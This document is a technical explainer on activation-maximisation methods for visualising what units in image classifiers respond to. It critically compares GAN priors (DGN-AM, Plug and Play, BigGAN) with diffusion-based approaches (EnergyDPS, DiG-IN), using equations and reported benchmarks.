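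Nguyen and colleagues also tried a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of places. Other researchers had already studied its fifth-layer units by sliding a patch across real photographs, noting where covering the image lowered a unit's activation, and asking people to name the regions found this way. The DGN-AM pictures matched those names. For a unit labelled as a TV screen detector, the pictures also showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues read this as extra information about the unit, but the generator could have added the people itself if its training images included many televisions with people on them. In the fully connected layers, the pictures tended to blend several objects. These findings all come from looking at example pictures, without a count of how often the methods agreed.

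### Activating two units at once

The same search can target two units, but maximising the sum of their activations usually doesn't work. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the search produces a bell pepper and no candle. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the two activations:

$$\max_z \; s_1(G(z)) + s_2(G(z)) - \lambda\|z\| - \gamma\,\big|s_1(G(z)) - s_2(G(z))\big|.$$

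The results varied with the pair. Pairing "brambling", a small bird, with "goldfish" produced an image of a red brambling. Pairing it with "gazelle" produced a brambling with horns, and pairing it with "dining table" produced a brambling sitting on a table. "American lobster" and "candles" produced an image of people eating a lobster from a plate, and "prison" and "candles" produced a prison at night.

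Pairing one unit with many others also produces varied pictures of what that unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues made about thirty for the "brambling" unit. These pictures show what can appear on or around the bird while the unit still responds, but not what usually accompanies high activation, because the researcher chose the partners. The penalty also treats equal activations as equally strong responses, which may be wrong if the units have different ranges.

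An image generated to activate the "hartebeest" unit tends to activate the "impala" unit as well, since the two antelopes look alike. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest searching for an image that raises one activation while lowering the other, to see what the classifier uses to tell the two animals apart.

### Different starts, nearly the same picture

The main failing of DGN-AM is that its searches tend to find nearly the same picture. For "cardoon", searches from different random codes all produced a close-up of the plant against a green background, with small differences such as two flowers or three, or a slightly different viewing angle. Nguyen and colleagues found with their planetariums that running the search for longer did not help.

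A person looking at nine such pictures might conclude that the unit responds to only one kind of scene, when in fact the search reached the same peak nine times. The penalty and the clipping keep codes within a plausible range, but they don't account for which combinations of entries occur in real photographs.

### What Plug and Play added

The remedy was to learn what realistic codes look like. The sampler described earlier needs the gradient of $\log p$, and a denoising autoencoder can estimate it. This is a network $R$ that receives data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added and learns to return the clean original. Its correction points from the noisy input towards more probable data, and for small $\sigma$

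$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is easy to check for a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best guess at the original, given a noisy value $x$, is $R(x) = x/(1+\sigma^2)$. The right-hand side is then $-x/(1+\sigma^2)$, which approaches $-x$, the gradient of the log of the normal density, as the noise shrinks. Diffusion models rely on the same relationship but learn to denoise at many noise levels instead of one.

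Applied to codes, with the constant $\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\epsilon_1$, the update becomes

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(z_t) - z_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid G(z_t))}{\partial z_t} + \epsilon_3 n.$$

Nguyen and colleagues tried four versions, which differ mainly in what plays the role of $R$.

PPGN-x is the slow, blurry pixel version described earlier. It has no generator, and $R$ denoises the image itself.

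PPGN-h reuses the DGN-AM generator and adds a separate seven-layer network that denoises fc6 codes. It explored faster than PPGN-x, but its images were about as repetitive as those of DGN-AM. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the denoiser had learned the distribution of codes poorly because its input was only lists of 4,096 numbers.

The denoiser in Joint PPGN-h passes each code through an image. The generator $G$ turns the code $z$ into an image, and CaffeNet, acting as the encoder $E$, turns the image back into a code, so $R(z) = E(G(z))$. To make this a proper denoiser, the generator was retrained with noise added to the codes, the pixels and the intermediate features, and with a fourth loss for recovering the original code. The search then moved between different images much more readily, and the images improved.

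The last version, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, drops the noise in training and the fourth loss. It produced the best images, although it moved between pictures slightly more slowly than the version with noise. Its generator trains on the same three losses as the one in DGN-AM, so the important addition is in the search. At each step, the method draws the image for the current code, uses CaffeNet to compute a new code from that image, and moves the current code very slightly towards the new one. A code unlike any photograph's tends to change on this round trip. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator could still draw a recognisable version of an image after they added noise worth 20% of the average activation to its code, which suggests that the round trip can bring unusual codes closer to those of photographs. They preferred this version for its better images, although its mathematical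 argument is weaker because the formula for $\log p$ assumes a denoiser trained on noisy inputs.

They also varied the generator's losses. Without the adversarial loss, the images were blurrier. For the feature loss, comparing images at the end of the convolutional layers worked better than comparing them at fc6 or at both points.

They measured only the final version and compared it with photographs and with AC-GAN, an earlier GAN that generates an image for a given class label. The accuracy column shows how often Inception, a separate classifier, assigned an image to its intended class. The similarity score compares pairs of images from the same class, so a lower score means more variety.

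| Images | Inception accuracy | Similarity within a class | Classes more varied than the least varied real class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| Plug and Play, 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| Plug and Play, shrunk to 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN, 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not given | 847 of 1,000 |

The Plug and Play images were far more recognisable than AC-GAN's but no more varied, and they had much less variety than photographs. They also came from a search for high classifier confidence, so the accuracy figure may overstate how natural they look. Nguyen and colleagues compared the four versions with each other and with DGN-AM by eye. The improvement in variety over DGN-AM is easy to see in the published pictures, but they did not measure it. The DGN-AM images in that comparison also looked slightly worse than the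 originals, because the 2016 settings suited short searches and Nguyen and colleagues needed long ones.

### The strongest examples or the typical ones

DGN-AM pictures of a class look like the nine training photographs that activate the class output most, while Plug and Play pictures look more like a random sample of photographs from the class. The Plug and Play pictures for "volcano" included snow and forest, one or two peaks, volcanoes with and without eruptions, and both day and night scenes.

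Part of the difference probably comes from using $\log p(y\mid x)$ as the target. Its gradient with respect to the class's own output is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which falls to 0.03 when the class probability reaches 0.97. The pull towards realistic codes can then move the image to other scenes that the classifier also labels as volcanoes. The gradient of the raw activation does not shrink in this way, so a search that targets it keeps increasing the activation. But changing the target is not enough without the learned prior, because DGN-AM still got stuck when Nguyen and colleagues reran it with the log-probability.

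The strongest examples show which features activate a unit most. For "cardoon", they suggest that a close view and a green background both increase the activation. The top photographs already show this, though, so a generator that reproduces them is mainly useful to someone who doesn't have the photographs. Predicting how a classifier will treat ordinary inputs requires typical examples, including those that activate the unit only moderately. A varied set can also reveal unexpected responses, such as the AlexNet face detector's response to house windows. For most interpretive work, a varied set seems better, provided each picture is shown with its activation so that readers can tell strong responses from weak ones.

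A hidden unit has no class for its pictures to be typical of. For such units, Plug and Play targets the unit's activation relative to the other channels at the same position, so the pictures are typical of images in which the unit is much more active than those channels. They may leave out images that activate the unit more strongly but also activate several other channels.

### BigGAN and StyleGAN2

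Later GANs drew much better images, and they changed which codes a search could use. BigGAN, which trained on ImageNet, takes two inputs. A noise vector of 140 numbers controls things like pose, and an embedding of 128 numbers specifies the class. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, searched for the embedding $c$ and left the noise random:

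$$\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid G(c, z))\big].$$

In practice, they averaged over 20 noise vectors, replaced them every 20 steps, and stopped after 200 steps. DGN-AM has to run a new search for every picture, whereas this method searches once for an embedding that then produces a new picture from each new noise vector in a single pass. Averaging over noise also discourages collapse, because a single good picture no longer satisfies the objective. Collapse still occurred in about 2% of runs, where the embedding gave similar images for every noise vector.

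Li and colleagues searched for new class embeddings to improve BigGAN's images, not to interpret a classifier. For some classes its images varied little, and for "window screen" it produced only unrecognisable patterns until they replaced the embedding. On 50 classes with low variety, searching close to the original embeddings reduced the average similarity within a class from 0.46 to 0.44, compared with 0.43 for photographs. A second measure of variety rose from 0.61 to 0.63, still well below the 0.70 for photographs. Two of the three realism scores got worse and the third improved. In a survey, 52 people rated the new images more varied in 42 of the 50 classes and more realistic in 22, but the researchers had hand-picked the embedding for each class from 20 candidates.

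The search could also find embeddings for scenes that are not ImageNet classes. For "hotel room", the closest class was "quilt", which mostly produces beds and blankets, but the search found an embedding that produces bedrooms with lamps and windows. Across 50 such scene categories, a scene classifier assigned the intended label to 49% of the images generated from the embeddings found by the search, compared with 17% for the nearest ImageNet classes and 57% for real photographs.

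In one preliminary test, Li and colleagues steered BigGAN with four different classifiers, including one trained to withstand small pixel changes, and saw no substantial difference between the resulting images. The classifiers may have learned much the same things about these classes. Or BigGAN may draw its own version of a class whenever any competent classifier steers it toward that class, in which case its images would reveal little about a particular classifier. Li and colleagues had no reason to investigate which explanation was right, since they only needed good images.

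*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) did use StyleGAN2 for interpretation, searching its codes for images that activate units in the top convolutional layer of a classifier of celebrity photographs. The generator draws only faces, the subject that DGN-AM had handled worst. If a unit responds to a hat brim, a microphone or a patch of background, the search can show this only in a picture that also contains a face. The paper notes that researchers usually look for priors that add as little bias as possible, and calls the use of generators an exception. It also cautions that a gradient-based picture shows only one facet of what a unit does.

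### GAN priors in recent work

Recent papers on artificial networks offer several alternatives to a GAN, including the pixel penalties of *SALVE* and the diffusion model of Zhou and colleagues. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) visualises neurons with MACO, which holds the strength of each spatial frequency fixed and adjusts only the phases. These papers show that researchers can now use a simpler constraint or a more capable generator instead of a GAN, but they are too few to establish how common GAN priors still are.

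*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), which makes images for regions of the human brain, argues that GAN and diffusion methods restrict researchers to a small set of architectures and training objectives, and gives this as a reason to avoid generators altogether. This objection is too strong for DGN-AM, which keeps the generator separate and only requires the network under study to be differentiable. But someone still has to train a generator that covers the right kind of image, and DGN-AM's pictures got worse as the network under study became less like CaffeNet.

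## Diffusion models: guiding each denoising step

The natural way to steer a diffusion model is to nudge the image towards higher activation at each denoising step. At most steps, however, the image is still too noisy for a network trained on clean photographs, and a unit's gradient may have little to do with how it responds to photographs. Luo and colleagues, working on brain regions, found that guidance computed on the noisy latent converged poorly.

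### The exact correction

The aim is to sample from the tilted distribution $q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}$. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of natural images after $t$ steps of added noise, and $q_{\beta,t}$ the same for images from $q_\beta$. The diffusion model's noise prediction supplies the gradient of $\log p_t$, because

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

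Sampling from $q_\beta$ requires the gradient of $\log q_{\beta,t}$ instead, which has one extra term:

$$\nabla \log q_{\beta,t}(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big].$$

The expectation is over every clean image $x_0$ that could have become $x_t$ when noise was added, weighted by its probability. The extra term pushes $x_t$ in the direction that makes these possible originals activate the unit more. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact term, run in continuous time, draws from $q_\beta$. Nobody can compute the expectation for photographs, because early in sampling almost any photograph could have become $x_t$, so practical methods approximate it.

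### A classifier trained on noisy images

If the target is a class label $y$, $p(y \mid x_0)$ replaces $e^{\beta s(x_0)}$, and the expectation is the probability that the noisy image came from a picture of class $y$, which a network can learn to estimate. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on ImageNet pictures, noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images, and called the resulting method classifier guidance.

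Each ordinary denoising step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. The guided step draws it from

$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu + w\,\Sigma\, g,\; \Sigma\big), \qquad g = \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. Over the short distance of one step, the classifier's log-probability is close to a straight line, so only the mean moves, as in the one-dimensional tilting example. Theory calls for $w = 1$.

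At that setting, the classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. Raising the scale brought the probability to nearly 100% and made the class recognisable. Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on a diffusion model that received no class labels. FID measures the distance between generated and real images using features from the Inception classifier. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

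| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Strong guidance made the images more convincing but less varied. With a diffusion model that already received the class label, FID improved from 10.9 without guidance to 4.6 at a guidance scale of 1, then worsened to 9.1 at a scale of 10, where recall had fallen to 0.32.

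Classifier guidance works well for generating pictures of a class, but it is awkward for interpretation because the noise-tolerant classifier is a new network with its own hidden units. Its gradients describe that network, not the one under study. One could instead train a small network to predict the exact correction for one particular unit. Zhou and colleagues considered one such method, contrastive energy prediction, but rejected it because it needs new training for every feature and every value of $\beta$, and a sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features.

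Image generation moved away from separate classifiers. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) combines the predictions of a conditional diffusion model with those of an unconditional one. This doesn't help with an arbitrary hidden unit either, because someone would have to train a diffusion model conditioned on the unit's activation.

### Predicting the clean image first

The other approach leaves the network under study unchanged and gives it a cleaner image. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* to recover a photograph $x_0$ from a blurred or incomplete measurement $y = \mathcal{A}(x_0) + n$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the known blurring process and $n$ is noise. The same obstacle arises there, because the measurement depends on the clean image and the sampler has only $x_t$.

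Their solution uses the estimate $\hat x_0$ that a diffusion model can produce at any step. With an accurate model, this estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. Chung and colleagues replace the average of a function over those images with the function's value at the average image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_0)\mid x_t\big] \;\approx\; f(\hat x_0), \qquad \hat x_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t].$$

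For a straight-line function the two sides are equal. For any other function they can differ, and the difference is called the Jensen gap. Chung and colleagues prove an upper bound on it for measurements with Gaussian noise. The bound grows with how sharply the measurement can change as the image changes, and with the average distance between the possible originals and their mean. It doesn't apply to a unit's activation, which has no measurement noise. But the dependence on distance suggests that the substitution is least accurate early in sampling, when the possible originals differ most and the broad layout of the picture isn't yet settled.

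The unit's network then receives a blurry average, which is easier to process than static but still unlike the photographs the network was trained on.

The gradient has to travel back from the activation to $\hat x_0$, and from there through the diffusion model to $x_t$. For an accurate model, the second part has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t).$$

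The covariance describes how the possible originals differ from one another. If none of them contains a certain pattern of static, they don't vary in that direction, and the push towards it disappears. A push towards a dog remains if some of the originals show dogs and others show cats. A GAN's generator filters the gradient in a similar way, but the diffusion model's filter also changes with the noise level.

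### EnergyDPS, line by line

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2024) writes out the update for measurements. After the ordinary denoising step, one subtracts $\zeta_t \nabla \|y - \mathcal{A}(\hat x_0)\|^2$, which moves the image towards agreement with the measurement. EnergyDPS puts the unit's activation in place of the squared error. It starts from pure noise and repeats four operations:

1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ and compute the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ from its output.
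2. Take the ordinary denoising step,
$$x'_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, x_t + \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(1-\alpha_t)}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 + \sigma_t z .$$
3. Run $\hat x_0$ through the network under study, read off $s(\hat x_0)$, and backpropagate through both networks to $x_t$.
4. Add the scaled gradient,
$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \zeta_t\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat x_0).$$

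The second operation is the denoising step of Ho and colleagues, rewritten as a weighted sum of the noisy image $x_t$ and the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$. At the noisiest step nearly all the weight is on $x_t$, and at the last step all of it is on $\hat x_0$. Later denoising steps can repair an unnatural change that guidance makes early on, but the last change goes directly into the finished image.

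The update depends only on the product of the guidance strength $\beta$, which is the same at every step, and the step size $\zeta_t$, which sets how the guidance is distributed across steps. $\beta$ has its theoretical meaning only if $\zeta_t$ equals $(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which on the schedule of Ho and colleagues falls from about 0.02 at the noisiest step to 0.0001 at the last. Zhou and colleagues instead used the step sizes from diffusion posterior sampling, set what they call the guidance learning rate to 0.1, and adjusted the guidance until the samples reached the activation they wanted. The number they set still controls how strong the guidance is, but it need not equal the $\beta$ of the tilted distribution.

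They also cap the guidance, switching it off for any step in which the activation of $\hat x_0$ exceeds a chosen level. This prevents an occasional extreme activation from dominating the picture, but it is another departure from the theory. A tilted distribution has a tail of images whose activations are well above the mean, and the cap probably trims that tail.

The paper's main text claims a proof that EnergyDPS samples faithfully from the tilted distribution, but the appendix proves this only for the ideal sampler with the exact correction. The appendix describes EnergyDPS as a plug-in approximation to that ideal sampler.

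### When the average image leaves the unit silent

A one-pixel example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a clean image is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the unit's activation is $s(x) = \max(0, x - 0.5)$. The unit outputs 0.5 for +1 and nothing for −1. Partway through sampling, at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the predicted clean image is $\hat x_0 = \tanh(\sqrt{2}\, x_t)$. With $\beta = 2$, the exact correction and the EnergyDPS version of it, $\beta \nabla s(\hat x_0)$, are:

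| $x_t$ | Chance that the original is +1 | $\hat x_0$ | Exact push | EnergyDPS push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | −0.61 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 1.78 |

At $x_t = 0$ the originals are evenly split between -1 and +1, so a push towards +1 would raise the expected activation. But their average, $\hat x_0$, is 0, where the unit's activation and gradient are both zero. The guidance starts only once $\hat x_0$ passes 0.5, when the chance of ending at +1 is already 75%, and it is then more than five times too strong.

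If guidance starts only when the chance of +1 reaches 75%, it can put at most two thirds of the samples at +1, however high $\beta$ is. Let $f$ be the fraction of unguided runs that ever reach this level. Every run that ends at +1 passes through it, and if the steps are small, three quarters of the runs that reach it end at +1. Half of all unguided runs end at +1, so $0.75 f = 0.5$ and $f$ is two thirds. In the remaining third, guidance never starts, so none of those runs end at +1. Exact tilting, by contrast, puts 73% of the samples at +1 when $\beta = 2$ and 99% when $\beta = 10$.

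Using a blurry average can also overestimate a unit's response. A unit that responds to smooth grey would be highly active on the average even if none of the possible originals contained any grey, and the guidance would steer the image toward a response that no finished picture can produce.

Real units can be silent too. Zhou and colleagues work with features that are zero wherever they are not among the 64 strongest at a position in the image. With $A$ for a feature's strength at each position, their blend of maximum and average, which they call the mix strategy, is

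$$s = 0.3\,\max_{u,v} A_{u,v} + 0.7\,\operatorname*{mean}_{u,v}\, \max(A_{u,v}, 0).$$

The average gives no gradient at positions where $A$ is zero or negative. The maximum does not cut off negative values, so it could give a gradient for a feature that is below zero everywhere, if $A$ is measured before the top 64 are selected. If $A$ is measured afterwards, a feature that misses the top 64 at every position gives no gradient, and the mix strategy doesn't help. The paper does not specify whether $A$ is measured before or after the selection.

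One of its measurements suggests that $A$ comes after the selection. For feature number 81, unguided images had a mean activation of 0.001, which would be expected if the feature were exactly zero in nearly all of them and something of a coincidence otherwise. Guided images still reached a mean of 16. The feature can become active at any of 256 positions and over many steps, so chance may be enough to start the guidance. For a rarer feature, guidance might start late or not at all, and the images would then tend to show whichever trigger happened to appear in an unguided draft.

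Image restoration researchers have developed more accurate approximations. Boys, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2023), in *Tweedie Moment Projected Diffusions for Inverse Problems*, use higher-order information about the possible originals in addition to their mean. The one-pixel example suggests why this could help: averaging the activation over a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, instead of evaluating it at 0, gives 0.20, and this average rises as the mean rises. For a real unit, this could mean running the network under study on several variants of $\hat x_0$ at every step. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) describes sequential Monte Carlo methods as having a sound theoretical basis. These methods run many samples in parallel and reweight them along the way, which multiplies the computation. EnergyDPS uses neither higher-order information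 nor sequential Monte Carlo.

### Weak and strong guidance

If the guidance is too weak, the diffusion model generates a plausible photograph unrelated to the unit. If it is too strong, it outweighs the denoising and produces an $x_{t-1}$ unlike any noisy photograph the model saw in training. The model's next prediction of the clean image is then less reliable, and the prior no longer constrains the search.

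Zhou and colleagues used KID, another distance between sets of images based on Inception features, to measure how far the samples for feature 81 moved from the prior. They used 2,000 images at each guidance strength. The KID between two independent sets of unguided images was 0.32. Between guided and unguided images, it was 29.7 when the guided images had a mean activation of 6.2, 49.5 at 10.3, and 64.7 at 16.2.

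Some of this movement is intended, since even real tennis photographs would be far from a random sample of ImageNet. KID cannot distinguish the intended movement from drift caused by the approximation or by excessive guidance, so these measurements confirm that adjusting the guidance strength works but don't show which strength to use.

### Image quality on DINOv3

The main test of EnergyDPS used DINOv3, a family of vision networks that learn from images without labels. Zhou and colleagues chose layer 20 in stage 2 of a large convolutional version, which outputs 768 numbers at each of 16 × 16 positions in an image. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose encoder also takes input from neighbouring positions, on a million ImageNet images until it explained 85% of the variance in the layer. Their prior was an existing diffusion model for 256 × 256 ImageNet images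 that takes no text or label.

They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion. Each method made pictures for the same 100 features, picked at random from those with high activations. They tuned all three methods to roughly match the activation of the top four ImageNet photographs, so that none could gain realism by activating the feature less. They then scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality that don't require an original for comparison. Higher scores are better on both.

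| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS clearly leads on QualiCLIP. On NRQM, it scores far higher than MACO and almost the same as DiffExplainer. The paper's text describes EnergyDPS as comparable to MACO and better than DiffExplainer on NRQM, but its table contradicts this. The text does match the separately reported scores for feature 9863, where NRQM was 8.86 for EnergyDPS, 8.16 for MACO and 3.89 for DiffExplainer. For feature 4831, also reported separately, MACO scored only 3.76. Because scores vary this much between features, the averages would be easier to judge if the paper gave their spread.

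The advantage also depends on the layer. At layer 5, EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO on both QualiCLIP (0.719 against 0.444) and NRQM. At layer 25, their QualiCLIP scores were nearly equal (0.428 and 0.427), but EnergyDPS still scored much higher on NRQM.

The baseline that Zhou and colleagues call MACO complicates the comparison. They expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a procedure that changes pixels directly and encourages stability under simple transformations, whereas MACO usually keeps frequency strengths fixed. Their baseline may therefore be closer to the older pixel searches than to the usual MACO, which would help explain the high-frequency artefacts they found in its pictures.

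The comparison with DiffExplainer changes the generator as well as the steering method. Zhou and colleagues argue that this puts EnergyDPS at a disadvantage, because DiffExplainer uses Stable Diffusion, which is the stronger model. But their own diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, as was the transcoder, and the target activations also came from ImageNet. This may have made those activations easier to reach with natural-looking pictures.

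Because the activations were roughly matched, the scores are reasonable evidence that EnergyDPS can excite a feature as strongly as the other methods while producing a cleaner image. The scores cannot show that the objects in the image excite the feature. NRQM, for example, was designed to rate enlarged photographs, and a sharp but irrelevant background could raise it.

### Time and memory

Each EnergyDPS step runs the diffusion model and the network under study, then backpropagates through both. *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) describes backpropagating through the diffusion model as standard in existing methods of this kind. This takes time, and also memory, because the intermediate results must be stored for the backward pass. Zhou and colleagues measured the computing resources used per picture on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor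 with 80 GB of memory.

| Method | Seconds per picture | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | 4,252 | 3.8 GB |
| MACO | 48 | 7.6 GB |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14.2 GB |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 25.9 GB |

EnergyDPS needs about twice the time and memory of MACO, and a little under half the time of DiffExplainer.

The figure for dataset search greatly overstates the time needed per feature when many features are studied. It covers a full scan of ImageNet to find the best photographs for one feature, but a single scan computes the activations of every feature in the transcoder, so it can collect the top photographs for all of them. Feature numbers in the paper go up to at least 9,863. Four EnergyDPS pictures for each of 10,000 features would take about 44 days on one such processor, while the scan takes little more than an hour. It would therefore make more sense to scan the dataset first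 and synthesise pictures only for features whose photographs leave it unclear what the feature responds to.

Faster samplers could narrow the gap. With classifier guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol cut the number of steps from 250 to 25, and FID rose only from 4.6 to 5.4. Their sampler was deterministic. It added no fresh noise, so there was no Gaussian whose mean the guidance could shift, and they instead subtracted $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x_t)$ from the predicted noise. A unit's gradient can be used in the same way. It is less certain that EnergyDPS would work with so few steps, because each push would have to be larger and an inactive unit would have fewer chances to become active. Zhou and colleagues leave faster sampling to future work.

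## Diffusion models: optimising the starting noise and the prompt

Guidance has to measure the unit's activation on a blurry prediction, because the image is not finished yet. The alternative is to let the diffusion model finish, measure the activation on the finished image, adjust the starting noise or the prompt, and run the model again. The denoising steps do not change. This method treats the whole sampler as a single generator, and its inputs play the same role as a GAN's code.

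A text-to-image model has two inputs that a search can adjust, the starting noise and the conditioning. DiG-IN adjusts both. DiffExplainer and DEXTER leave the noise random and adjust only the prompt, which DEXTER builds from real words.

### From the finished picture back to the inputs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that draws pictures from text prompts. The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise at every step, so the same inputs give a different picture each time. DiG-IN uses a deterministic sampler called DDIM instead:

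$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon .$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent, $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\hat x_0$ is the clean latent implied by that prediction. Each step estimates the clean latent and mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level. All the randomness is now in the starting noise $x_T$.

The predicted noise combines one prediction made with the prompt and one made with an empty prompt:

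$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_t) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing_t)\big].$$

$C_t$ is the conditioning from the prompt, $\varnothing_t$ is the conditioning from the empty prompt, and $w$ controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture. Normally both conditionings are the same at every step. DiG-IN gives each step its own copy and optimises all the copies together with the starting noise:

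$$\max_{x_T,\;C_1,\dots,C_T,\;\varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T}\; s\big(\mathrm{Dec}(x_0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the latent decoder. One round of the search has four parts:

1. Run every denoising step with the current inputs and decode the picture.
2. Cut random crops from the picture, add a little noise to each, and average the unit's activation over them.
3. Backpropagate through the network under study, the decoder, and all the denoising steps in reverse order.
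4. Move the starting noise and all the conditionings a small step along their gradients.

The conditioning $C_t$ enters at step $t$ and affects the picture through every later step, so its gradient is a product:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial C_t} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{t-2}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial C_t}.$$

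A long product like this can easily vanish or explode. Each DDIM step helps by adding a correction to a rescaled copy of $x_t$, which, as Augustin and colleagues note, lets the gradient flow easily.

Memory is the bigger problem, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step, and DDIM needs at least 20 steps to make a good picture. DiG-IN therefore uses gradient checkpointing. The forward pass keeps only the latents between steps, and the backward pass reruns each step just before it needs that step's intermediate results. This reduces peak memory to roughly what one step requires, and the gradient is still exact.

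The optimisation requires extra computation. In one of their experiments, which compared two classifiers, they used 25 denoising steps and 15 rounds of optimisation. Each step needs two noise predictions, so the denoising network runs forward 750 times. It runs forward another 750 times when the backward pass repeats those runs, and the backward passes themselves add further computation. Drawing a picture from a prompt takes 50 runs.

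The crops and noise in the second part are meant to keep the search from finding tiny patterns that excite the unit but that a person wouldn't notice. The diffusion model already makes such patterns hard to generate, but Augustin and colleagues found that the crops and noise led to more meaningful changes. On a photograph of a house finch, the plain gradient for the class "gold finch" was noisy and not concentrated on the bird. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the photograph concentrated it on the bird, although too much added noise made it too coarse to use.

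The objective has no term for naturalness, so the images look natural only because the diffusion model can't easily produce unnatural ones and the search is short.

### Where the search starts

In such a short search, the result depends heavily on the starting point. To choose one for its neuron visualisations, DiG-IN takes the five training photographs that activate the neuron most and uses CogAgent, a model that answers questions about pictures, to list the main objects in them. For each object name, Stable Diffusion generates eight images from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the name. DiG-IN starts optimising from the conditioning whose eight images have the highest mean activation.

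Averaging over eight images makes the starting point less likely to depend on a single image that happens to activate the neuron strongly. But the names come from the top five photographs, so the method does not check dataset examples independently. If the neuron also responds to something absent from those photographs, the search is unlikely to start near it.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons in the last layer before the class outputs of a large ImageNet classifier. For three of these neurons, they compared training photographs, pictures generated from the best object name alone, and pictures generated after optimisation. The table gives the activations for two examples of each.

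| Neuron | Best object name | Training photographs | Prompt alone | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | water | 7.95, 7.24 | 0.02, 2.12 | 17.61, 16.42 |
| 798 | water | 5.84, 5.31 | 0.81, 0.35 | 10.66, 12.83 |
| 90 | hill | 7.57, 5.89 | 0.23, 2.51 | 7.90, 15.13 |

The object names alone barely activate these neurons, and optimisation raises the activations well above that level. Optimising therefore works better than a one-word prompt chosen automatically, but a more specific prompt than "water", written by someone who had looked at the photographs, might also work.

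The optimised pictures also activate the neurons more than any training photograph does. For fifteen other neurons, the mean activation of the generated pictures exceeded the highest activation in the training set by between 3% and 110%. Such pictures may exaggerate what the neuron responds to. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparisons by aiming to match the activation of the top photographs.

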